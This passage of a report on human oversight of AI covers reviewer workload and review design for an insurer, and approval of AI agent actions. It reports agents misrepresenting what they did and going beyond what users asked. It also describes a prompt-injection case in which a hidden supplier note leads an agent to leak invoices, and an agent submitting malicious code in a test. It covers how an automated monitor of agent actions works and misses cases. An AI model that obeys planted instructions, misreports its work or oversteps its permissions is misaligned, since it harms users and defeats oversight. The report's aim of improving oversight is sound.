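Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Some of the doctors also saw a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each piece of advice, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of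 different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than doctors who had the advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. Half of the cases contained errors, which is far more than a deployer would accept. The score also combines cases with good and bad advice, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors.

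Qazi and colleagues call the prompts a behavioural nudge, but the lights also gave doctors what was in effect a second opinion from three other models. Doctors may have done better because of that opinion rather than because they paid more attention. If so, the method will work less well where the models make the same mistakes. A green light on a wrong answer might even make a reviewer less careful.

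### Time and caseload

Reviewers need time to form their own judgement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Suppose the insurer needs 400 reviews a day and allows six minutes for each, which comes to 40 hours of review. Five people could do this only if they reviewed cases for eight hours a day and never took a break or a holiday. If each person can do five hours of careful review a day, or 50 cases, the insurer needs eight reviewers at work each day. If a fifth of the staff are away on an average day, it must employ ten.

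Some cases also require a phone call to the patient's doctor. If one case in ten takes an extra 20 minutes, the total rises to 3,200 minutes.

| Assumptions | Reviewers at work | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of review a day, no absences | 5 | 5 |
| Five hours of review a day, a fifth of staff away | 8 | 10 |
| The same, with a 20-minute call in one case in ten | 11 | 14 |

An insurer with only five reviewers would have four at work on an average day. If each spent five hours reviewing, they would have three minutes per case, regardless of the written procedure.

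The insurer should also check whether six minutes is enough, for example by timing clinicians who decide similar requests without AI. A target for the number of finished cases can lead reviewers to spend less time on each case than planned, because those who fall behind have no other way to catch up. Managers should therefore decide in advance whether to call in more staff or accept a delay when there are too many cases.

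An organization can detect this problem fairly early from the system's logs. If the time per case and the number of overrides both fall as the queue grows, the reviewers are probably checking less carefully.

### Reasons to agree with the AI

A reviewer may have the time and information to disagree but still prefer not to. In Chan's experiments, people whose bonuses depended on loan repayment asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations that might have revealed discrimination. They avoided explanations less when these appeared purely financial or left out borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that they were avoiding uncomfortable facts rather than extra reading. An insurer that rewards nurses for reducing treatment costs could expect them to behave similarly.

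A reviewer's duties can conflict even without a bonus. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look less suitable on paper. Giving the fairness check to someone else would help, if that person has the authority to change the list.

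The EDPS points out that reviewers may also fear the consequences of overriding the AI, especially if it later turns out to be right. To protect them, managers can judge both overrides and confirmations on what the reviewer knew at the time. They can also examine confirmations as closely as overrides, because reviewers who are questioned only when they override will learn to confirm.

The problem is harder when the AI is very good. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less incentive to make an effort as the AI improves, so a person working with a better AI can perform worse than one working with a weaker AI. This is Bainbridge's concern about long periods of acceptable operation, expressed in economic terms.

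Reviewers may also lose motivation when the work is dull and they can't see its results. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and sharing cases with one another gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the AI only once. The study is too small to show how motivation affects the share of errors reviewers catch, but it suggests that an insurer should tell nurses what happened after they reported a problem.

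Reviewers can also override too often. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed, so managers should not treat a high override rate as proof of careful work.

### Training and loss of skill

General knowledge of AI does not seem to be enough. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in 5 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for those who said they were not at all familiar. But accuracy was slightly lower among clinicians who reported greater familiarity. This is weak evidence because the clinicians rated their own familiarity, but it suggests that people can learn to distrust AI without learning to tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

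Training should probably include mistakes that the particular system makes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training became better at identifying them later. A nurse could decide cases in which the insurer reversed its refusal, and then see why each refusal was wrong.

Reviewers also need to keep the skills to judge a case for themselves. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) raises the same concern as Bainbridge about newer staff who never get the practice that develops judgement. It adds that the gap in their skills may stay hidden until a new kind of problem appears that nobody knows how to handle.

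The obvious way to maintain reviewers' skills is to have them work regularly without the AI. They decide some cases before seeing any AI output, then compare their answers with the AI's. This gives them practice, and patients still get whatever benefit the AI provides. The cases need to be real or realistic, and varied enough to include difficult ones, because routine decisions such as approving a standard blood test do little to maintain judgement.

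### A review screen and procedure for the insurer

Suppose the insurer reviews 400 requests a day, of which the model has recommended refusing 360 and has already approved 40. Nurses decide all 40 approvals and a random 40 of the refusals unaided. Because these 80 cases are split equally, the nurses cannot guess the model's answer. Eight nurses would each decide ten unaided cases a day, which is about an hour's practice.

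For the other 320 cases, the left side of the screen shows the request, the insurer's rule for the treatment and the patient's full, searchable record. The right side shows:

- the model's recommendation and the part of the rule that the patient supposedly fails;
- links to passages in the record that support the refusal and to any that count against it;
- a warning if the vendor has reported poor results for this kind of case, or if another company's model would approve the request.

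The screen shows no written argument for the recommendation. The warning from another model is adapted from the trial of nudges, but without that trial's green light, which might discourage checking. Four buttons of equal size appear below: approve, refuse, ask for more information, and pass to a doctor.

The numbers in the procedure are reasonable starting points, which the insurer should adjust after testing:

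1. The system holds every recommended refusal until a nurse or doctor decides. If the deadline passes first, it approves the request, so that understaffing costs the insurer money instead of costing the patient treatment.
2. The nurse checks the relevant part of the record and phones the patient's doctor if something important is missing. Managers allow six minutes for an ordinary case and extra time for calls.
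3. In an unaided case, the nurse records an answer before the screen shows the model's. A nurse who then changes the answer must name the fact that justified the change.
4. The nurse gives a one-sentence reason for every decision and cites a page of the record. An approval takes effect immediately, and managers cannot reverse it to save money.
5. If nurses report the same mistake three times in a week, a named manager must stop using the model for that kind of request until someone has investigated.
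6. Nurses receive no bonus for refusals or speed. Each month, they discuss a mixture of confirmations and overrides with a doctor, including cases in which an appeal later showed who was right.

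## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money, and many agents stop to ask a person for permission. That person often sees only the next step, described in the agent's own words, whereas the insurer's nurse decides a whole case with the patient's record open.

An agent's account of its own actions may be wrong. Some of the user complaints collected in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) are about agents that misrepresented what they had done. The paper recommends giving users independent evidence, such as screenshots or short video replays.

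Even an accurate description of the next step can leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who doesn't know what went into the file several steps earlier has no reason to refuse.

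The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In the table, refusing an unsafe request counts as a catch and refusing a safe one as a wrongful override.

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
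| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

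Reviewers with more information also refused more safe requests, which matters more when few requests are unsafe. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and these rates still held, the fullest display would stop about three more harmful actions than the short description, but would also block about 58 more harmless ones. That may still be worthwhile, since an agent can often try another way after a wrong refusal, but a file leak can't be undone.

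### How products ask for permission

Current products combine several patterns:

- **Asking every time.** The agent waits for approval before each command or change.
- **Allow-lists.** The user writes rules that let certain actions run without a prompt.
- **Plan approval.** The user approves a plan before the agent starts work.
- **Approval of risky actions only.** The agent asks before steps such as payments or permanent deletions.
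- **A second automated check.** Another AI model examines each action and blocks the dangerous ones.
- **Review of finished work.** The agent works alone and a person examines the result, such as a proposed change to a program.

OpenAI gave Operator, an agent that used a web browser, three levels of control. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator asked the user to confirm before it took actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

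Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users to approve its actions by default. In August 2026 Anthropic began switching most individual and team customers to "auto mode", in which a second model checks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit the project's own files freely. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), go to the second model. A fast filter that leans towards blocking screens these first, and a slower check reconsiders any it flags.

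The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve a command. The model did worse in tests when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and the results of earlier commands. Nobody ran the same test on people, but the result is a reason to show human reviewers the command before the agent's explanation.

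### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that occurs when a person must approve many similar requests. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed.

These figures do not prove that users had stopped reading, because most commands are harmless. A plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may be how a user asks for changes. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused it when it appeared early in a session, compared with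 about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they might have been more careful at work. But real users also try to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half the users of the command-line version have written allow-rules for shell commands, many broad enough to allow practically anything.

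Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline over a session. The commands were obviously dangerous, which made the test fairly easy, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the checking model missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In the cases it missed, the model usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

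### Rules and plans made in advance

If people tire of prompts, they could make some decisions beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

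People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these excesses. A second group reviewed only the actions that an automated check flagged as suspicious, and blocked 53.9 per cent. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40 per cent.

The rules did little because people mostly avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. The group that reviewed each action individually let through 40 per cent of the excessive actions. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't make people more careful, so reducing prompts is not enough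 by itself.

Both of Yan's other groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were excessive. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary use. Some of the excessive actions in Yan's study were also mild. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only about a fifth of those who reviewed every action let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

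Approving plans seems more promising. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but planning was less helpful for stopping a problematic action once it had started. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. An approved plan therefore reduces the need for later checks but is a poor substitute for them.

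### How developers supervise agents

Software developers have the most experience overseeing AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on mid-2025 interviews with 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its finished work, but rarely watched it as it ran.

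They also took shortcuts. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan, or accepted code because it passed its tests. Others skimmed the output, or trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language well. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar language removes the check where the reviewer is already least able to notice a mistake.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the basic checks. They warned participants that the checks did not cover everything. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the failures with a confidence rating, the rating was four or five out of five.

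People who fixed the fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. Seeing the agent fail may have briefly made participants more alert. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

People who take part in an agent's work may catch mistakes that a final review would miss. In Microsoft's *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people used a spreadsheet agent that let them intervene at each step, and they found errors they would not have found by examining the finished sheet. However, they had to stay involved throughout, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

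Reviewing finished work can still stop serious harm. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, a human maintainer caught and refused malicious code that an agent had submitted to an open-source project during one of the institute's tests in July 2026.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures follow from how companies design agents. A user has to get their own work done while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual judgements. Mitchell and colleagues also write that "oversight degrades the overseer", sharing Bainbridge's concern about lost skills.

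They add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, approvals from tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later versions of the agent would then be harder to review properly.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, because it comes mostly from other kinds of automation, general AI use and people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility but do not measure it.

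One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That makes the job harder, but people may still be able to learn it. The programming study gives slightly more direct evidence. People who knew the programming language better were better at fixing hidden faults, but those with more experience of agents were not. This suggests that maintaining skill in the underlying work would help, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it along with breaks, rotation between tasks and reviewing related actions together.

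### Keeping approval for a short list

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, doubts that people should approve agents' actions one by one. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Brandwine told The Register that people asked to do this repeatedly start well but soon do a poor job. Brandwine compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

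Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", which means that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, and the logs record which agent acted on whose behalf. Amazon also prohibits certain destructive actions and limits each agent's permissions. Accountability gives employees a reason to set up agents carefully, but only the limits can stop an outage in progress.

*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) points out that Amazon sells services for running agents and benefits if customers drop human checkpoints. Amazon still uses some checkpoints itself. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added reviews by senior engineers after incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted programming. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools. The added reviews are compatible with Brandwine's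 argument, because an engineer who examines a finished change makes one considered decision instead of approving hundreds of small steps.

Human approval can also be limited to a short list of actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes letting low-risk steps run with logging and generally requiring a preview or approval for high-impact ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all coding but switches back to individual review when the work affects other teams.

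The evidence for keeping the list of actions that need approval short is mostly indirect, since none of these studies compared the catch rate at five prompts a day with the rate at 200. But the earlier cost formula favours short lists, because failing to catch a deletion may destroy a company's records, while wrongly refusing an action usually causes only a delay.

### Sorting ten actions

Suppose the insurer uses an agent to maintain its claims software and help with office work. It could sort ten typical actions like this:

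| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project's files | Run and log | It changes nothing |
| Edit code in a folder that keeps old versions | Run, then review the finished change | The insurer can undo it |
| Install software already on the project's list | Run and log | Someone has already chosen it |
| Move old drafts to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | Automated check | The agent may pick the wrong files, but staff can restore them |
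| Cancel a computing job after the request "cancel my job" | Automated check; ask if more than one job fits | The job may belong to someone else |
| Email a claims file to an outside auditor | Person approves | Nobody can reliably recall it |
| Pay a new supplier | Person approves | The money may be hard to recover |
| Permanently delete patient records | Person approves | Nobody can undo it |
| Put new code into the live claims system | Engineer approves after reviewing the code | A fault could affect every patient |
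| Use a password found while searching files | Block | Nobody gave the agent that access |

The insurer can shorten the approval list by making actions reversible, as the 30-day bin does for deleted drafts. The approval screen for the email should show which records the attachment came from. Otherwise, the reviewer could make the same mistake as in the invoice example.

If an agent takes 200 actions a day and the reviewer spends 33 seconds on each, as with the fullest display that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewing them all takes 110 minutes. If only five actions need human review, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in 25.

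The list also needs limits that apply to several actions combined. If the insurer later lets the agent make payments below €100 without approval, it should cap the daily total, because the agent could otherwise make 50 payments of €99 in a day.

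## Testing whether a review point works

The insurer's log of sign-offs would look much the same whether the nurses caught 10 per cent of the model's errors or 90 per cent.

In a recruitment example from the ICO, a hiring manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another with a click because an automated process gave a low score. The manager's name would appear beside both decisions, so a log of names wouldn't show the difference. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), organisations should also record how the person was involved. That makes the log more informative, but it doesn't show that the review worked, because a reviewer can describe a review accurately and still have missed an error.

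Better evidence of whether a review point works comes from five sources, listed from weakest to strongest: review times, override rates, a blind second review, seeded errors, and a trial that compares the AI alone, a person alone, and the two together.

### Review times and override rates

Review times can show that a review was too quick. If a clinician needs at least two minutes to read the relevant pages, a nurse who confirmed a refusal after 20 seconds did not read them. The insurer can time a few clinicians to set a minimum, then count the reviews that fall below it. A long review time does not prove that the review was good, because the nurse may have spent the time waiting for a slow computer.

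For a supervisor on the loop, the delay before someone acts matters more. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides this delay into the time from an AI agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. Measuring the three intervals separately shows whether the organisation needs faster detection or more reviewers.

Override rates are easy to collect and easy to misread. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 cases in which the AI has made 40 errors, and each overrides 30:

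| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 28 | 3 |
| Correct outputs changed to wrong ones | 2 | 27 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 7.5% |
| Wrongful override rate | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 14 | 64 |

Without review, 40 decisions would be wrong, so reviewer B makes things much worse. A manager who saw only the 3 per cent override rate could not tell the two reviewers apart.

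The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* treats analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject outputs as a key part of monitoring. The reasons are more useful than the count, but the count has two uses. If the organisation knows the AI's error rate from another source, the override rate shows the maximum share of errors that reviewers could have caught. For example, if the AI makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers override only 10 cases, they cannot have caught more than 25 per cent of the errors. And if the system assigns cases to reviewers at random, a large and lasting difference between their override rates means that at least one of them is making many mistakes.

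### A blind second review

In a blind second review, another clinician decides a random sample of the same requests without seeing the model's recommendation or the nurse's decision. If the nurse and the second clinician disagree, a third clinician decides, also without seeing the earlier answers. The third clinician should also review some of the requests on which they agreed, because two people can make the same mistake.

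Second reviewers need a written method. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, on its audits of recruitment AI suppliers, found that staff doing informal reviews were typically untrained and did not check consistently or thoroughly. Disagreements between such reviewers would partly reflect their different habits.

This test uses the model's real errors, and it estimates the wrongful override rate reasonably well because most of the sampled outputs are correct. It estimates the catch rate much less precisely. If 2 per cent of refusals are wrong, a sample of 500 contains only about ten errors. If the nurses caught six of the ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 31 to 83 per cent.

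### Seeding errors

The insurer can get more errors to measure by planting them. A seeded error is a known mistake among real cases, and the test records whether the reviewer catches it. The insurer could run the test like this:

1. **Choose realistic errors.** Start with mistakes that appeals and blind reviews have uncovered. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs, used figures from the wrong period or company and figures with transposed digits. The insurer's equivalents would be an old test result, another patient's scan or the rule for a different drug.
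2. **Include omissions.** The model might overlook a line showing that a cheaper treatment had already failed. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.
3. **Build the cases.** Copy closed requests, remove anything that identifies the patient, and have two clinicians agree on the right decision. Make the model's recommendation and its links to the record consistent with the error, as they would be if the model had really made it.
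4. **Hide them.** Put the cases in the ordinary queue at all times of day, with believable names and dates. Tell the nurses that tests take place, but not when.
5. **Protect patients.** Give each test case a tag that the nurse cannot see and that stops the system from sending letters or payments. The doctor's phone number in the file should reach the test team. If real patients are waiting too long, pause the test.
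6. **Add correct cases.** Include some recommendations that the clinicians agree are right, since a nurse who overrides everything would catch every seeded error.
7. **Give feedback.** After the nurse decides, show that the case was a test and where the evidence was. Use the results for training, not for pay or discipline, or nurses will put their effort into spotting tests.

Errors planted to test a review point need to include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. People may do better, but an insurer that planted only visible mistakes could not find out whether its reviewers catch omissions. Litvak did not measure how often the systems criticised sound passages.

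Where the error enters the process also matters. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) argue in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, that organisations should validate human review as part of the workflow. A reviewer at the end of the process may reject an absurd conclusion but have no way to detect an earlier omission that the screen does not show. If nearly every nurse misses the same seeded error, the cause is more likely to be the screen than the nurses.

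The nurses should also work under ordinary conditions during the test. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught about a third of the seeded errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not test people, but a test that gave nurses unlimited time would probably overstate their usual catch rate.

### How many errors to seed

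If the insurer seeds 60 errors in a month of 20 working days, nurses will see three a day among 400 cases. If they catch 39, their catch rate is 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 52 to 76 per cent. This result rules out a catch rate of 90 per cent but does not settle whether the nurses meet a target of 70 per cent.

An interval of about ±5 percentage points would take roughly 350 seeded errors. Seeding them all in one month would add 17 or 18 a day to the seven or so real ones, which might make the nurses unusually alert. Spreading them over six months avoids this, but the result then averages over any change in the nurses' performance.

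Sixty errors are far too few to rank individual nurses, because each of eight nurses would see only seven or eight. A nurse who caught five out of eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31 to 86 per cent, so a manager should not conclude much from one bad month.

The correct cases in step 6 have a similar limitation. If nurses wrongly override none of 60, their wrongful override rate could still be 5 per cent, which would do a lot of damage when the AI is usually right. The blind second review gives a better estimate of that rate because it includes hundreds of correct outputs.

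### Fake guns in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, bomb or other banned item into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The US aviation regulator was showing such images to baggage screeners by 2000 (Orrd, *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, 2000). Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

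According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the system displays a message when the screener detects the fake item, misses it, or raises an alarm when the system has inserted nothing. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

Some evidence suggests that testing improves performance as well as measuring it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people searching for rare targets benefited when researchers scattered test targets among their ordinary searches. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests that feedback may also help by keeping screeners motivated, since they hardly ever see a real bomb. The catch rate the insurer measures during testing therefore depends partly on the testing, and may fall if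 the tests stop, so a small permanent programme is better than a single large audit. The seeded errors should also vary, or nurses may learn to look only for wrong dates.

The results can also show when performance drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study of airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting images at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says little is known about how performance changes over a session. An insurer could compare catch rates early and late in a shift.

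Clinicians can disagree about whether a treatment is appropriate, unlike whether a bag contains the fake gun, so the insurer should seed only errors that its clinicians agree are errors. The measured catch rate will then cover only clear mistakes and will probably overstate how often nurses catch borderline ones.

Tests of this kind are much less established for AI. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option. In these, a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information, presumably to see whether the reviewer gives way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and measuring the share that gets past both AI monitors and people. It reports that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review those monitors' alerts.

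### Better judgement or more suspicion

A catch rate can rise because reviewers have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or just because they are overriding more outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, distinguishes between these explanations. Gaube and colleagues apply it to people who monitor AI.

In the standard model, every case gives the reviewer some degree of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average than correct ones, but the two overlap, and the reviewer overrides when the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages. Response bias, written *c*, describes where the reviewer sets the threshold. If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the wrongful override rate, then

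*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards accepting the AI's output.

Here are three invented results for 1,000 cases with 40 AI errors:

| Nurses | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | *d*′ | *c* | Wrong decisions after review |
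|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 65% | 1% | 2.7 | 0.97 | 24 |
| After a warning to be more suspicious | 80% | 3% | 2.7 | 0.52 | 37 |
| After a better screen design | 80% | 1% | 3.2 | 0.74 | 18 |

The warning and the new screen raise the catch rate equally, but only the screen makes the nurses better at recognising errors. The warning lowers their threshold for overriding, which prevents six missed errors but causes about 19 more wrongful overrides. The warning is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a wrongful override.

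Research on baggage screening suggests that people miss more threats when threats are rare, mainly because they need stronger evidence before reporting one. If the same is true of AI errors, reviewers who work with a very accurate model will become reluctant to override it, even if they can still recognise a mistake. A test in which half of the cases are wrong would then probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice.

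### A trial with three groups

Seeded errors do not show whether the organisation would do better without the review, or without the AI. To find that out, it has to compare the AI alone, a person alone and the two together on similar cases.

The insurer could do this without putting patients at extra risk. The system already stores the model's recommendation for every request, which gives the result for the AI alone. Under the procedure described earlier, nurses decide a random 40 of the recommended refusals each day before they see the model's answer, which gives the result for a person alone. The other 320 give the result for the two together. A panel of clinicians would then judge a sample of cases without knowing which group each came from.

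For the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 94 and 96 per cent accuracy, the insurer would need about 1,900 cases in each of the two groups of nurses' decisions. It would collect enough unaided refusals in about ten weeks, but the panel would need more than 600 hours at ten minutes a case. The insurer might therefore run the full trial when it introduces the model and after major changes, and rely on seeded errors in between.

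The unaided group also becomes a less reliable comparison over time. Nurses who have worked with the model for two years may have lost some skill, which would make the combination of nurse and model look better than it is. If the insurer has results from before it started using the model, those are a better baseline.

### Two standards of success

The insurer can judge the results by either of the standards that Schlicker and colleagues propose: beating the AI alone, or doing no worse than an unaided person. The choice can change the verdict, as these invented accuracy figures show:

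| AI alone | Person alone | Both together | Beats the AI? | No worse than the person? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 95% | Yes | Yes | Keep the arrangement |
| 96% | 90% | 94% | No | Yes | Let the AI decide, if that is lawful and acceptable |
| 85% | 92% | 90% | Yes | No | Let the person decide without the AI |
| 95% | 93% | 91% | No | No | Redesign, or use either one alone |

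If an organisation could properly let the AI decide alone, it should require the person and the AI together to do better than the AI. If a person has to make the decision, the two together need only do no worse than that person would unaided. If the organisation is free to use the AI, the person or both, the two together should do better than either alone, a result Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

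A "no worse" standard needs a margin, such as one percentage point, that the organisation chooses before the trial. Otherwise a harmful system could pass because the trial had too few cases to show a significant difference. If some errors are much worse than others, either standard should measure harm rather than the number of mistakes.

An average can also hide what happens when the AI breaks down. In the heart-sound experiment, once the AI was failing, participants did worse with it than without it. An organisation that keeps reviewers mainly for emergencies should simulate one to test whether they take over.

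### When to redesign or remove a review point

Gaube and colleagues note that legal criteria for oversight are hard to turn into measurements, so an organisation usually has to set its own targets. It should do so before it sees the results. The insurer might use these triggers:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 5 per cent of reviews are shorter than the minimum time | Find out why, then add staff or send fewer cases |
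| The whole interval for the catch rate is below the target | Redesign the review |
| Nurses catch visible errors but miss omissions | Change what the screen shows |
| Nurses miss a seeded error that could have caused serious injury | Search recent real cases for the same mistake at once |
| Wrongful overrides do more harm than the caught errors would have done | Limit the review to riskier cases |
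| Nurses with the AI do worse than unaided nurses | Withdraw the AI until a new test shows an improvement |
| After a redesign, two tests show worse results than the AI alone | Remove the review, if the law allows |

With 39 of 60 errors caught, the upper end of the interval is about 76 per cent, so a target of 80 per cent would trigger a redesign. If the target were 70 per cent, which is inside the interval, the insurer should collect more data instead.

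When results fall outside the target, the ICO suggests temporarily increasing human scrutiny. This helps if reviewers were short of time, but people who cannot recognise the errors will mostly use extra checks to override correct outputs. The ICO also suggests preparing a fallback, such as a return to manual decisions, which is safer if staff do better without the AI than with it.

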